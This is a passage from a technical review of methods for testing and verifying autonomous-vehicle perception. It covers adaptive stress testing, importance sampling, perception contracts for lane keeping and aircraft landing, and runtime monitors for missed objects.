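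Wrong probabilities for the conditions also distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and 1% otherwise. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters with pedestrians, the overall miss rate is 1.19%. If the real share is 4%, the rate is 1.76%, almost 50% higher.

Wiesbrock suggests reusing old test results by assigning each test to a cell and weighting the cells by their real frequency. This corrects the average but cannot add information. If a cell accounts for 10% of driving and contains only ten tests, all successful, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, which would add 2.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

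A correct average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, although the system is 200 times more likely to miss someone with dark skin. The remedy is to require the same failure rate for each group and to run enough tests on each.

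Software updates make it harder to estimate failure rates from driving, because miles driven by one version are direct evidence about that version only. If a 100-car fleet receives an update every six weeks, each version drives about 2.5 million miles. If no deaths occur in those miles, the developer can conclude only that the death rate is below about 120 per 100 million miles, or 110 times the human rate. Retraining a network can also alter its behaviour on inputs that nobody meant to affect, which weakens any argument that an update changed little.

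The most serious problem is that sampling from a model of the ODD can't produce a condition the model leaves out. A rule of thumb from Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough idea of how often such conditions occur. If 100,000 randomly chosen drives contain 50 kinds of hazard that appear only once each, then roughly 50 in 100,000 future drives, or 0.05%, will contain a kind nobody has recorded. If 30,000 simulated tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.01%, the real rate could still be 0.06%, and most of it would come from hazards outside the model.

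### Adaptive stress testing

When failures are rare, random sampling spends almost all its tests on successes. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead searches for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to LiDAR perception in simulated rain. The search treats a recorded drive as a series of decisions:

1. The simulator loads the recording and resets the perception system.
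2. The search algorithm picks a disturbance for the next point cloud. It does so by choosing a random seed, which determines the points that the simulated rain removes, shifts or reflects.
3. The perception system processes the disturbed point cloud and updates its estimates of where other vehicles are and where they are going.
4. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and checks whether the system has failed.
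5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the system fails or the recording ends. The algorithm then starts again, using what it has learned.

The reward at each step is

- log p(a) for a disturbance a, while the drive continues
- 0 when the system fails
- −α, a large penalty, if the recording ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the most probable combination of disturbances earns the highest total reward. Suppose three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 each cause one failure, and disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 cause another. The products are 0.001 and 0.0025, so the second failure earns the higher reward, even though it includes the least likely single disturbance. An adversarial search accepts any change within its budget, however improbable. AST also doesn't need access to the network's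 gradients.

Delecki and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of disturbance sequences and tries branches more often if they have produced high rewards. In their first experiment, each LiDAR point on one turning vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. Each additional missing point makes a sequence nine times less probable (0.1/0.9 = 1/9), so the search favored sequences with fewer missing points. It caused a failure by removing 15 points in one time step. The detector then got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. An adversarial attack on the same recording removed 112 points.

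The main experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. The system consisted of a detector, a tracker and a module that predicts where vehicles will go. It failed if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than two metres from its true position, or predicted its final position with an error of more than 15 metres. Random search had the same number of attempts as AST, up to 2,000 per scene.

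| Method | Simulated rain | Scenes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5 to 15 mm/h | 22.1% |
| AST | 5 to 15 mm/h | 31.7% |
| Random search | 20 to 40 mm/h | 25.1% |
| AST | 20 to 40 mm/h | 51.2% |
| Adversarial attack | none | 69.1% |

The adversarial attack caused the most failures, but it removed an average of 8.1% of the points on the affected vehicle, choosing them for their importance to the detector. The rain found by AST removed less than 0.1%. All the failures in the table were tracking failures. When the researchers counted only wrong predictions, AST found failures in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%, while the attack found none. In one of these scenes, a vehicle accelerated straight ahead, but the rain made it appear to turn into the test car's lane, which could cause needless hard braking.

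AST clearly beat random search, but took 90 minutes per scene instead of 60. It is less certain that the failures it finds are likely on a real road. AST searches for the failures that are most likely in a rain simulator, and in the experiment by Khatounabadi and colleagues, training on simulated rain did not help a detector in real rain. The method also assumes that disturbances at successive steps are independent, whereas a drop of water stays on a sensor for many point clouds. Like other perturbation tests, AST can't add objects to a recording.

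*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that AST and a related method based on diffusion models found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which reduces many noise values to a few main patterns, to group the failures and trace them to specific flaws in perception. This helps engineers because a recurring flaw is easier to fix than a list of unrelated errors.

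### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

A search can also change the scene itself. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) described each test image by the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's contrast. A program pastes the car onto a photograph of a road and shrinks it towards the vanishing point as the distance grows. The search then covers three numbers instead of the 1,397,250 in the image. Because the program sets the car's position, it can also label every image correctly, however much the scene changes.

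Random points in such a space leave gaps and clusters, so the researchers used a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly. In one dimension it begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. The measure of evenness compares the share of points in any box with the box's share of the volume.

They also describe a search that learns as it goes. A statistical model predicts the detector's score for untested scenes, along with its own uncertainty, and the program tests the scene with the lowest value of

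predicted score − k × uncertainty

With k = 2, a scene with a predicted score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a value of 0.3, so it comes before a scene with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gets 0.5. The search thus prioritizes both scenes with low predicted scores and scenes with uncertain predictions.

In a demonstration with 1,000 evenly spread images, the detector SqueezeDet did well overall but had a blind spot for cars at middle distance on the right. Yolo got worse with distance and had a blind spot on the far left. An average score would have hidden these weaknesses. But all the images showed the same model of car on the same country road, and the researchers did not check the blind spots with real photographs, so the pasted car may be part of the cause. Evenly spaced tests are also practical only for a few features.

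### From found failures to a failure rate

Finding many failures does not measure how often they occur, and the probability of the most likely failure can be a very poor guide to the failure rate. For example, if a vehicle has 150 LiDAR points, each with an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the chance of losing one particular set of 15 points and no others is about 7 × 10^−22. The chance of losing exactly 15 points is about 11%, because there are so many such sets. The failure rate is therefore about 7 × 10^−22 if only one of these sets causes a failure and about 11% if they all do, but AST would report the same probability for the failure it found in either case.

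Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from a deliberately biased search. The tester draws conditions x from a distribution q(x) that makes likely failures more common, then gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real-world probability of x. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of tests.

Suppose that dense fog affects one drive in 1,000, and that the detector fails in 10% of foggy drives and never otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 drives would contain about one foggy drive, and nine times in ten it would contain no failure at all. The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 drives foggy:

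| | Real share | Share of tests | Weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 50 |
| No fog | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its typical error is about 14%. Random sampling would need about 500,000 drives to be as precise.

The reduction in tests depends on knowing where the failures are. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls the danger "under-coverage", meaning that the tester samples too rarely from conditions that cause a substantial share of the real failures. Suppose the detector also fails in 10% of drives into a low sun, which make up 1% of real driving, but the tester includes them only once in 10,000 tests. The true failure rate is now 11 in 10,000. About nine in ten runs of 1,000 tests will include no low sun, and their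 estimates will still be about 1 in 10,000. If a run does include one low-sun test and the detector fails it, that failure has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The underestimate is worse in practice because nothing in the results would reveal it.

Even in the original example, the tester has little evidence that the detector never fails without fog. The 500 fog-free tests only show that the failure rate without fog is below about 0.6%, which is 60 times the estimated overall rate. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to measure known dangers, but ordinary driving still requires many tests.

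*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error stays within a stated limit, with a stated confidence, for a finite number of samples. This is better than relying on the spread of the observed results, which is misleadingly small when the sample has missed an important condition. However, the guarantee applies only to the distribution the tester specified.

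### Generated test scenes

Most of these methods need far more scenes than anyone can stage, so their results depend on a simulator or an image generator. A million simulated drives without a failure show that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 3 in a million. Another million simulated drives won't reveal a failure caused by an effect the simulator leaves out, even if that failure happens once in 10,000 real drives.

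Generators have improved quickly. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 studies of scenario generation, and most of those it analyses in depth date from 2023 to 2025. Genesis, one of the newest systems, generates camera video and LiDAR point clouds that are meant to agree with each other, as they must to test a model that combines both sensors. Another, UMGen, generates the test car's motion, the map and the surrounding traffic together. Other tools use language models to turn a written description into a scenario that a simulator can run. Testers could use such tools to check how a model responds to a chain across a driveway or a load on the road without a recording of either.

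A scene that matches its description may still be physically impossible. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model can produce paths that no vehicle could follow. They also find that there is no standard way to measure the quality of generated scenes and that coverage of the conditions in particular ODDs is insufficient. Dangerous events are rare in the recordings used to train many generators, so the generators may be least accurate for the scenes that testers most want.

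Generated scenes also don't show how often such scenes occur on the road, because a generator can produce a thousand overturned lorries as easily as a thousand empty lanes. A tester who wants a failure rate has to take the frequencies from elsewhere, for example by sampling the conditions from a probability model like Wiesbrock's and using the generator only to render them.

Testers can check a generator against real recordings, as Loiseau and colleagues did for street scenes. For hazards that nobody has recorded, testers have to rely on generated scenes without this check.

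## Proving safety from a bound on perception error

A perception model reduces the hundreds of thousands of numbers in a camera image to the two that a lane-keeping controller uses: the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. An engineer can calculate how wrong those two numbers may be before the car leaves its lane. The calculation requires equations for the controller and the car's movement but no images, so it avoids the problem of generating realistic ones. Image tests then only have to show that the model's errors stay within the calculated limit.

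Such a limit is called a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions for a stated range of environments and a safe set of states R:

- **Conformance:** in each of those environments, the perception model's estimate in state x is always in M(x).
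- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays in R even if the controller receives the worst estimate that M(x) allows at every step.

If the vehicle starts in a safe state and both conditions hold, M(x) allows the real estimate, so the vehicle moves to a state that the worst-case analysis already includes. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never leaves R.

It is hard to write a contract that a perception model conforms to and that is also strict enough to prove the controller safe. Any model conforms to a contract that allows every possible estimate, but no controller is safe with arbitrary estimates. A contract that allows only perfect estimates makes safety easy to prove, but no real model conforms to it.

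A contract requires only that the model's estimate be close enough to the truth, so even an image completely unlike any recording can satisfy it, whereas a robustness certificate covers only images close to one recording.

### A lane-keeping example

Let x be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, with positive values to the right. At each step the controller steers back by a share k of the estimated offset x̂, and wind or an uneven road moves the car by a disturbance w of at most d:

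x′ = x − kx̂ + w, with |w| ≤ d

The estimate is the true offset plus an error e of at most ε:

x̂ = x + e, with |e| ≤ ε

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x′ = (1 − k)x − ke + w

Suppose the car has to stay within B metres of the centre and k is between 0 and 1. If it starts a step inside that band, its offset afterwards is at most (1 − k)B + kε + d. The car stays in the band if

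(1 − k)B + kε + d ≤ B

kε ≤ kB − d

ε ≤ B − d/k

With k = 0.5, d = 0.1 m and B = 0.5 m, the error may be at most 0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.3 m. If the car is at the right edge of the band (x = 0.5 m) and the estimate is 0.2 m, it steers back by 0.1 m, and the worst disturbance returns it to 0.5 m. If the estimate is 0.1 m, the car steers back by only 0.05 m and can end up at 0.55 m, outside the band.

The permitted perception error depends on the wind and the controller. If stronger wind raises d to 0.2 m, the permitted error falls from 0.3 m to 0.1 m. If the controller removes only a fifth of the estimated offset at each step (k = 0.2), the permitted error is zero even in the lighter wind. A perception model can therefore be accurate enough for one car but not for another.

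A single limit of 0.3 m is also stricter than necessary. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, point out that a car can tolerate larger errors in the middle of the lane than at the edge. In this example, the car stays in the band whenever x̂ is between 2x − 0.8 and 2x + 0.8:

| True offset (m) | Acceptable estimates (m) | Acceptable errors (m) |
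|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.25 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −0.55 to 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 |

At the right edge, the car can safely overestimate its offset by 1.3 m but underestimate it by only 0.3 m.

These ranges would also give perturbation tests a meaningful pass criterion. A tester who adds fog to a recording could check whether the lane estimate stays within the acceptable range, instead of reporting an average error at severity level 3.

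### Building contracts from data

The engineer knows the controller's equations but has to learn the perception model's errors from examples. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues divided the car's possible states into cells. In each cell they fitted a straight-line formula to predict the model's typical estimate, which allows for any consistent bias. They then used an optimiser to find the largest circle of estimates around that prediction that would keep the car safe. The resulting contract guarantees safety if every estimate stays within its circle, and they used the data to measure what share of the model's estimates do.

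Li and colleagues work in the opposite order. They choose a target for conformance, such as 90%, and make each set M(x) just large enough to contain that share of the sampled estimates. A second program then calculates all the states the vehicle could reach using estimates from these sets. If any are unsafe, the algorithm splits the set of starting states into smaller parts and removes environments in which the estimates are far from the truth. It repeats this until it either proves the vehicle safe or finds a set of starting states from which the vehicle is bound to become unsafe.

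Suppose that in the lane-keeping example the largest error is 0.15 m in daylight, 0.25 m at dusk and 0.45 m in low sun. A contract for all three conditions has to allow errors of 0.45 m, so the proof fails. If the contract excludes low sun, it only has to allow errors of 0.25 m, and the proof succeeds. The proof then covers daylight and dusk, and this list of conditions can help define the operational design domain.

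### The lane-keeping study

Astorga and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric car travelling at about 10 km/h. LaneNet, a neural network that detects lanes, estimated the car's offset and heading on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The researchers divided the car's states into 40 regions, covering offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees, and collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values.

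In each region, a learning program proposed a decision tree that accepted all the harmless estimates in the data. A solver then searched for an estimate that the tree accepted but that would violate the safety condition. If it found one, the learning program added it as a counterexample and proposed a new tree. (Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples caused by rounding. The researchers accepted the contract in those cases, but acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it.)

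The safety condition required that a combined measure of offset and heading error never grow from one step to the next. This was too strict near the centre of the lane, where a tiny perception error can make the car appear to be on the wrong side of the centre line and cause it to steer slightly outwards. The researchers therefore let the measure grow when it was small and the car was in no danger.

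After this change, all the sampled estimates were harmless in 30 of the 40 regions. In the most successful set-up, the program found contracts for all 40, but in the other 10 regions the contracts had to exclude some of LaneNet's estimates. Those regions included states where the car was near the edge of the lane and facing outwards. LaneNet often failed in these states, and the controller then steered the car off the road.

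On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly separated harmless from harmful estimates in 99.9% of cases in the safe regions. In the other regions, where the car was in more danger, they did so in only 80% to 89% of cases.

A contract can reveal errors that a closed-loop test would miss. In one image, the road had three lanes but LaneNet detected two, so the car's position estimate was wrong. The resulting steering was harmless at low speed but not at higher speed. A closed-loop test at low speed would have passed, but the estimate violates the contract, which must hold at every speed in its range.

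### The automatic-landing study

Li and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. They simulated the aircraft and the images but ran the actual perception code. The aircraft followed a 3-degree slope from 2.3 kilometres away and had to stay within a series of boxes that shrank towards the runway.

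The environment had two variables, ambient brightness and sun angle. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm had removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions. It had also removed a pocket of nearly normal brightness where sun glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, it kept some much dimmer conditions because the sunlight made up for the lack of ambient light. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction.

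To choose the number of samples, Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which relates the measured conformance p̂ to the true conformance p. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

They took 40,000 samples, so with 99.9% confidence the true figure is at most 0.9 percentage points below the measured one. The measured conformance was 92.4%. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, and the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. With so many samples, the difference is probably small.)

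The simulated landings largely agreed with the analysis:

| Light conditions | Landings | Stayed within the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the proved range | 30 | 30 |
| Outside it | 10 | 2 |

With a wider range of starting heights, the algorithm instead returned a set of starting states and light conditions that it predicted to be unsafe. All 30 landings simulated from that set left the boxes.

However, the proof assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, but some did not. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed, which leaves roughly 14 violations per landing. The aircraft evidently tolerated these violations, but the proof doesn't explain why. By the 3/n rule, 30 successes alone show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

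A second study, of a racing drone in simulated fog and poor light, used a target of only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was so sensitive. All 20 simulated flights inside the proved range were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe. The method therefore separated safe from unsafe conditions well, even though the assumption behind the proof was false for many estimates.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from safety to stability, which requires the aircraft to converge on its intended path. The paper applies the method to automatic landing, using rendered images and images from Google Earth.

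### Probabilities instead of a fixed bound

A fixed bound doesn't distinguish between a model that exceeds it once a year and one that exceeds it every minute. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead measure how often errors of each size occur. They divide the vehicle's states into tiles, collect many estimates in each, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each error size.

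Suppose that 10 of 200 estimates in a tile have a large error. The 95% interval for the probability of a large error is about 2.4% to 9%. If the vehicle crosses three such tiles and a large error in any of them causes a crash, its chance of crossing safely is 86% at the measured rate of 5%, but only about 75% at the highest rate in the interval. The method guarantees the lower figure.

For a whole system, the tiles and intervals form an interval Markov decision process, a model that gives the chance of moving from one state to another as a range. An existing program, called a probabilistic model checker, finds the lowest possible chance of success. The vehicle succeeds with at least this probability if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a stated confidence.

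The intervals describe only the environment that supplied the data. To use the model elsewhere, Peper and colleagues collect new estimates there and calculate, for each tile, the probability that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. In the example above, another 10 large errors in 200 would support the old model, while 60 would be strong evidence against it. They use the median probability across tiles as the overall confidence that the model still applies.

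The main test used a simulated agent that had to reach a target in a 12-by-12 area with noisy estimates of the target's position. In four sets of runs in the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant shift in the estimates, the confidence was zero.

This separation does not show whether the method would detect a moderate change, such as slightly thicker fog. The smallest shift tested had already reduced the success rate from 100% to about 50%, and the researchers excluded smaller shifts because they could not say for certain whether the old model still applied. Using the median also means that nearly half the tiles could be much worse than the stated figure. The lowest value would be safer, but tiles with little data often make it misleadingly low.

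Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale well. Their second test, in which a small car has to climb out of a valley, has only two state variables but needs 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions. Four variables with 50 levels each would need 6.25 million tiles, or 1.25 billion estimates at 200 per tile.

### Correcting estimates on the move

Checking an estimate against a contract requires the vehicle's true state, which is not available on the road. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore reverses the contract. Its neural network takes an estimate and returns a region that probably contains the true value. Training penalises large regions, because an enormous one would always contain the true value.

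This was tested on a real quadcopter that used a camera to locate a landing pad indoors. In the test data, the true position was outside the region less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely with the reversed contract, but not with a comparison controller that lacked it. Most of the error came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter, so the test is limited evidence about fog or glare.

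*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. A program estimates which true states could have produced the current perception output, picks the riskiest of them, and passes it to the controller. If the detector measures the vehicle ahead as 30 metres away, but the true distance could be from 22 to 38 metres, the car acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

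They combined three kinds of lane, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the YOLO detector and LaneNet, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect perception.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set. The results also depended heavily on the controller, although all three controllers used the same perception and correction method. The correction rescued 15 of 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third.

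The method's proof assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough to avoid a vehicle 22 metres ahead is also enough to avoid one 38 metres ahead. It doesn't generally hold for steering. If the car could be near either edge of the lane, steering left to avoid crossing the right edge could take it over the left one.

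### What remains of the coverage problem

The main objection to perception contracts is that researchers prove correctness but only sample conformance. Astorga and colleagues say that conformance cannot be formally proved, because there is no formal description of which images correspond to which true states. The proofs for lane tracking and landing systems show that these systems are safe if perception conforms to the contract, but the evidence that it conforms is limited to the images the researchers sampled. Popular accounts can leave out this condition, as when Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the research group has "managed to prove the safety" of these systems.

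Even so, the sampling problem is much smaller than before. In the lane-keeping study, 40 regions, three types of road and two kinds of light make 240 combinations, so the researchers had about 100 images for each. They could not cover the 10^20 combinations in a scene with 20 factors nearly as well. The contract's assumptions are also explicit, and engineers can measure how often the perception model violates the contract.

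But the number of combinations is small partly because the study did not vary conditions such as lane-marking wear, rain or dirt on the lens, any of which could produce errors that the sampled images do not show. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most. As with t-way testing, the result does not cover any condition missing from the list. Li and colleagues add that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in service have the same distribution as the samples.

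The statistical guarantee is also weaker than the word "proof" suggests. A car that makes 20 estimates a second makes 72,000 an hour, so a conformance rate of 99.9% allows 72 violations an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the average is less than one violation an hour, a tester would need about 216,000 independent samples without a violation. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the conformance rate as the probability that the system is safe.

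Safety also depends on the order of the violations. In the lane-keeping example, suppose a car in the centre of the lane overestimates its offset by 0.8 m. Without wind, it moves 0.4 m to the left, and an accurate estimate at the next step halves that offset. If the same error occurs twice in a row, the car ends up 0.6 m from the centre, outside the safe band. Low sun or a dirty lens can easily cause the same error in many successive frames.

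Missed objects are harder to include because a missed vehicle has no estimated distance, and so no distance error to limit. Miao and colleagues show a scene in bad weather in which the detector fails to find a vehicle. An engineer could instead write a contract requiring, for example, that the detector never lose a vehicle within 50 metres for more than half a second. Testing this contract would require sequences of images, and Astorga and colleagues leave contracts for sequences to future work.

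Crowded scenes increase the number of variables again. If each road user needs two numbers for position and one each for speed and direction, a junction with 12 road users has 48 variables. A separate contract for each road user would keep the number of variables down, but errors about one road user can depend on another, because a van can hide a cyclist and a detector can merge two pedestrians into one box. The proof also needs limits on how people move, and these are much less certain than the equations for a car's steering.

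A limit on position error may not be enough either. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, the Uber car badly mispredicted where the woman was going, even though its estimates of her position could have stayed within such a limit.

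## Monitoring perception in operation and arguing that a system is safe

Even a thoroughly tested perception model will eventually receive an input it handles badly. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the perception output can be trusted. If it raises an alarm in time, the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Tesla's degradation detection system is one example. A monitor can detect problems caused by hazards the developer didn't foresee, but only if the sensor data or the model's behaviour shows some sign that something is wrong.

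### What a monitor can measure

One common type of monitor measures how far a new input is from the training data. It can compare the network's internal outputs with those from training, as surprise coverage does. It can also use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild typical images, and treat a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. However, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey, points out that models can cope with unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. For example, a detector may easily find a car in front of a strange building but miss an ordinary pedestrian half hidden by a van. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that two older methods labelled tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects, so a car that relied on them could raise alarms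 all along a forest road.

Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of units each time. Similar confidences for a cyclist, such as 0.82, 0.79 and 0.84, suggest a reliable detection, while widely varying ones, such as 0.85, 0.30 and 0.55, suggest a doubtful one. The extra runs may take too long for a moving car. The model's ordinary confidence score needs no extra runs, but it is often high when the model is wrong. It is also little help with missed objects, which may have no box and therefore no score.

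A monitor can also apply perturbation testing to live data, by distorting each input slightly and checking whether the output changes. Such a monitor could raise a false alarm by flagging the two-pixel classifier's correct detection of a pedestrian. It could also miss an error, because a detector that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry may still not recognise it after a little blur. Ferreira and colleagues note that developers mostly use stability checks against adversarial inputs.

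Disagreement between sensors is more direct evidence of an error. If the LiDAR shows a cluster of points 20 metres ahead and the camera model labels the same area as free road, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can also compare successive frames and flag a pedestrian who vanishes and reappears. However, comparing sensors can only reveal errors in what they both measure. In the fault tests by Tian and colleagues, a colour shift in the camera made the Apollo system mistake a yellow traffic light for a green one. LiDAR doesn't measure the colour of a light, so comparing the two sensors would not have revealed the mistake.

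### Checking the ODD with vision-language models

A monitor can also check whether current conditions lie within the ODD. It can check some conditions with a clock and a map, but others, such as worn lane markings or sleet, require interpreting an image. Training a separate detector for each such condition would be slow, especially since developers revise their ODDs.

*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions, without training them for the task. The test set had 232 concepts with ten images each, and a model was right if its answer included the image's main concept. With a plain list of all the concepts, GPT-4o found 40% of them. Splitting the task into five specialised prompts with definitions and reasoning steps raised this to 73%. Asking the model to check its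 own answers instead lowered the figure to 36%. The table shows the share of concepts each model found with the best prompts.

| Model | All concepts | Road markings | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 62% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 46% | 32% |

Ünal and colleagues judge this insufficient for a stand-alone sensor on a vehicle, because a missed condition could let the system operate where it is unsafe. They consider it good enough for checking routes in advance, with a person reviewing the results. All four models are from 2024 or 2025, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

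The test was also fairly easy, because the images showed each concept clearly and mostly in daylight. The weather category had only 120 images, so the differences between the top three models there may be due to chance. Since each image had only one label, the researchers could not count false alarms. They did count them in a second test with coarser categories, where Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its reports were wrong. A false report can trigger a needless stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

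### A monitor for missed objects

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that estimates whether a LiDAR detector has just missed something. It works in four steps:

1. The detector, CenterPoint, processes a point cloud as usual.
2. A program summarises the activity in two early parts of the network, which have 384 channels in all. For each channel it calculates the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes 1,920 numbers.
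3. A small second network takes these numbers for the latest four point clouds, which span 1.5 seconds, and produces a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The researchers trained and tested the monitor on nuScenes. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user, or misplaced one by more than three metres, in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15%) were errors.

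At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor caught 66% of the error frames and falsely flagged 37% of the others. The table shows the trade-off at other thresholds, with counts calculated from the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report.

| Error frames caught | Other frames flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 3.5 |
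| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 4.4 |

Flagging frames at random would produce 5.6 false alarms per error caught, so at the 95% setting the monitor is only slightly better than chance. The test recordings total about 50 minutes, so there were 77 false alarms a minute.

The alternatives were worse. At the same 95% setting, a monitor that measured distance from the training data flagged 87% of the good frames, and a version of TRIM that used only the current point cloud flagged 82%. The detector's highest confidence score was worse than guessing at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so their highest score is also higher. They recommend using TRIM to supplement other evidence rather than to trigger alarms on its own.

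A developer might not achieve even these rates in service. The researchers used the test labels to choose the thresholds in the table, but a developer has to fix the threshold in advance. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of errors the monitor caught also varied considerably between three training runs.

The definition of an error is strict, since missing a car 45 metres away in the next lane counts as much as missing a pedestrian at ten metres. Ferreira and colleagues suggest building monitors for situations where a perception error would be dangerous. That would probably reduce needless alarms, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

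A threshold that suits ordinary conditions may also be too lenient in bad weather. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a camera detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model. The monitor accepts an image only if the similarity is above 0.843, a threshold chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. On general photographs, the detector found 64% of people overall and 84.5% of those in accepted images. With the same threshold, it found only 71% of people in accepted images of rain, snow and fog. These were not driving images, but the same could happen when a car drives from clear weather into fog.

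### False alarms when danger is rare

Errors were common in the TRIM test, but dangerous errors should be far rarer on the road. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous frames and falsely flags 1% of the rest. In a million frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and falsely flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. That is about 105 false alarms for each true one. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

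The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If its errors were independent, it would falsely flag only one in a million groups of three frames, and it would still catch 86% of dangers that last exactly three frames. But errors tend to repeat in successive frames, so waiting would remove far fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent.

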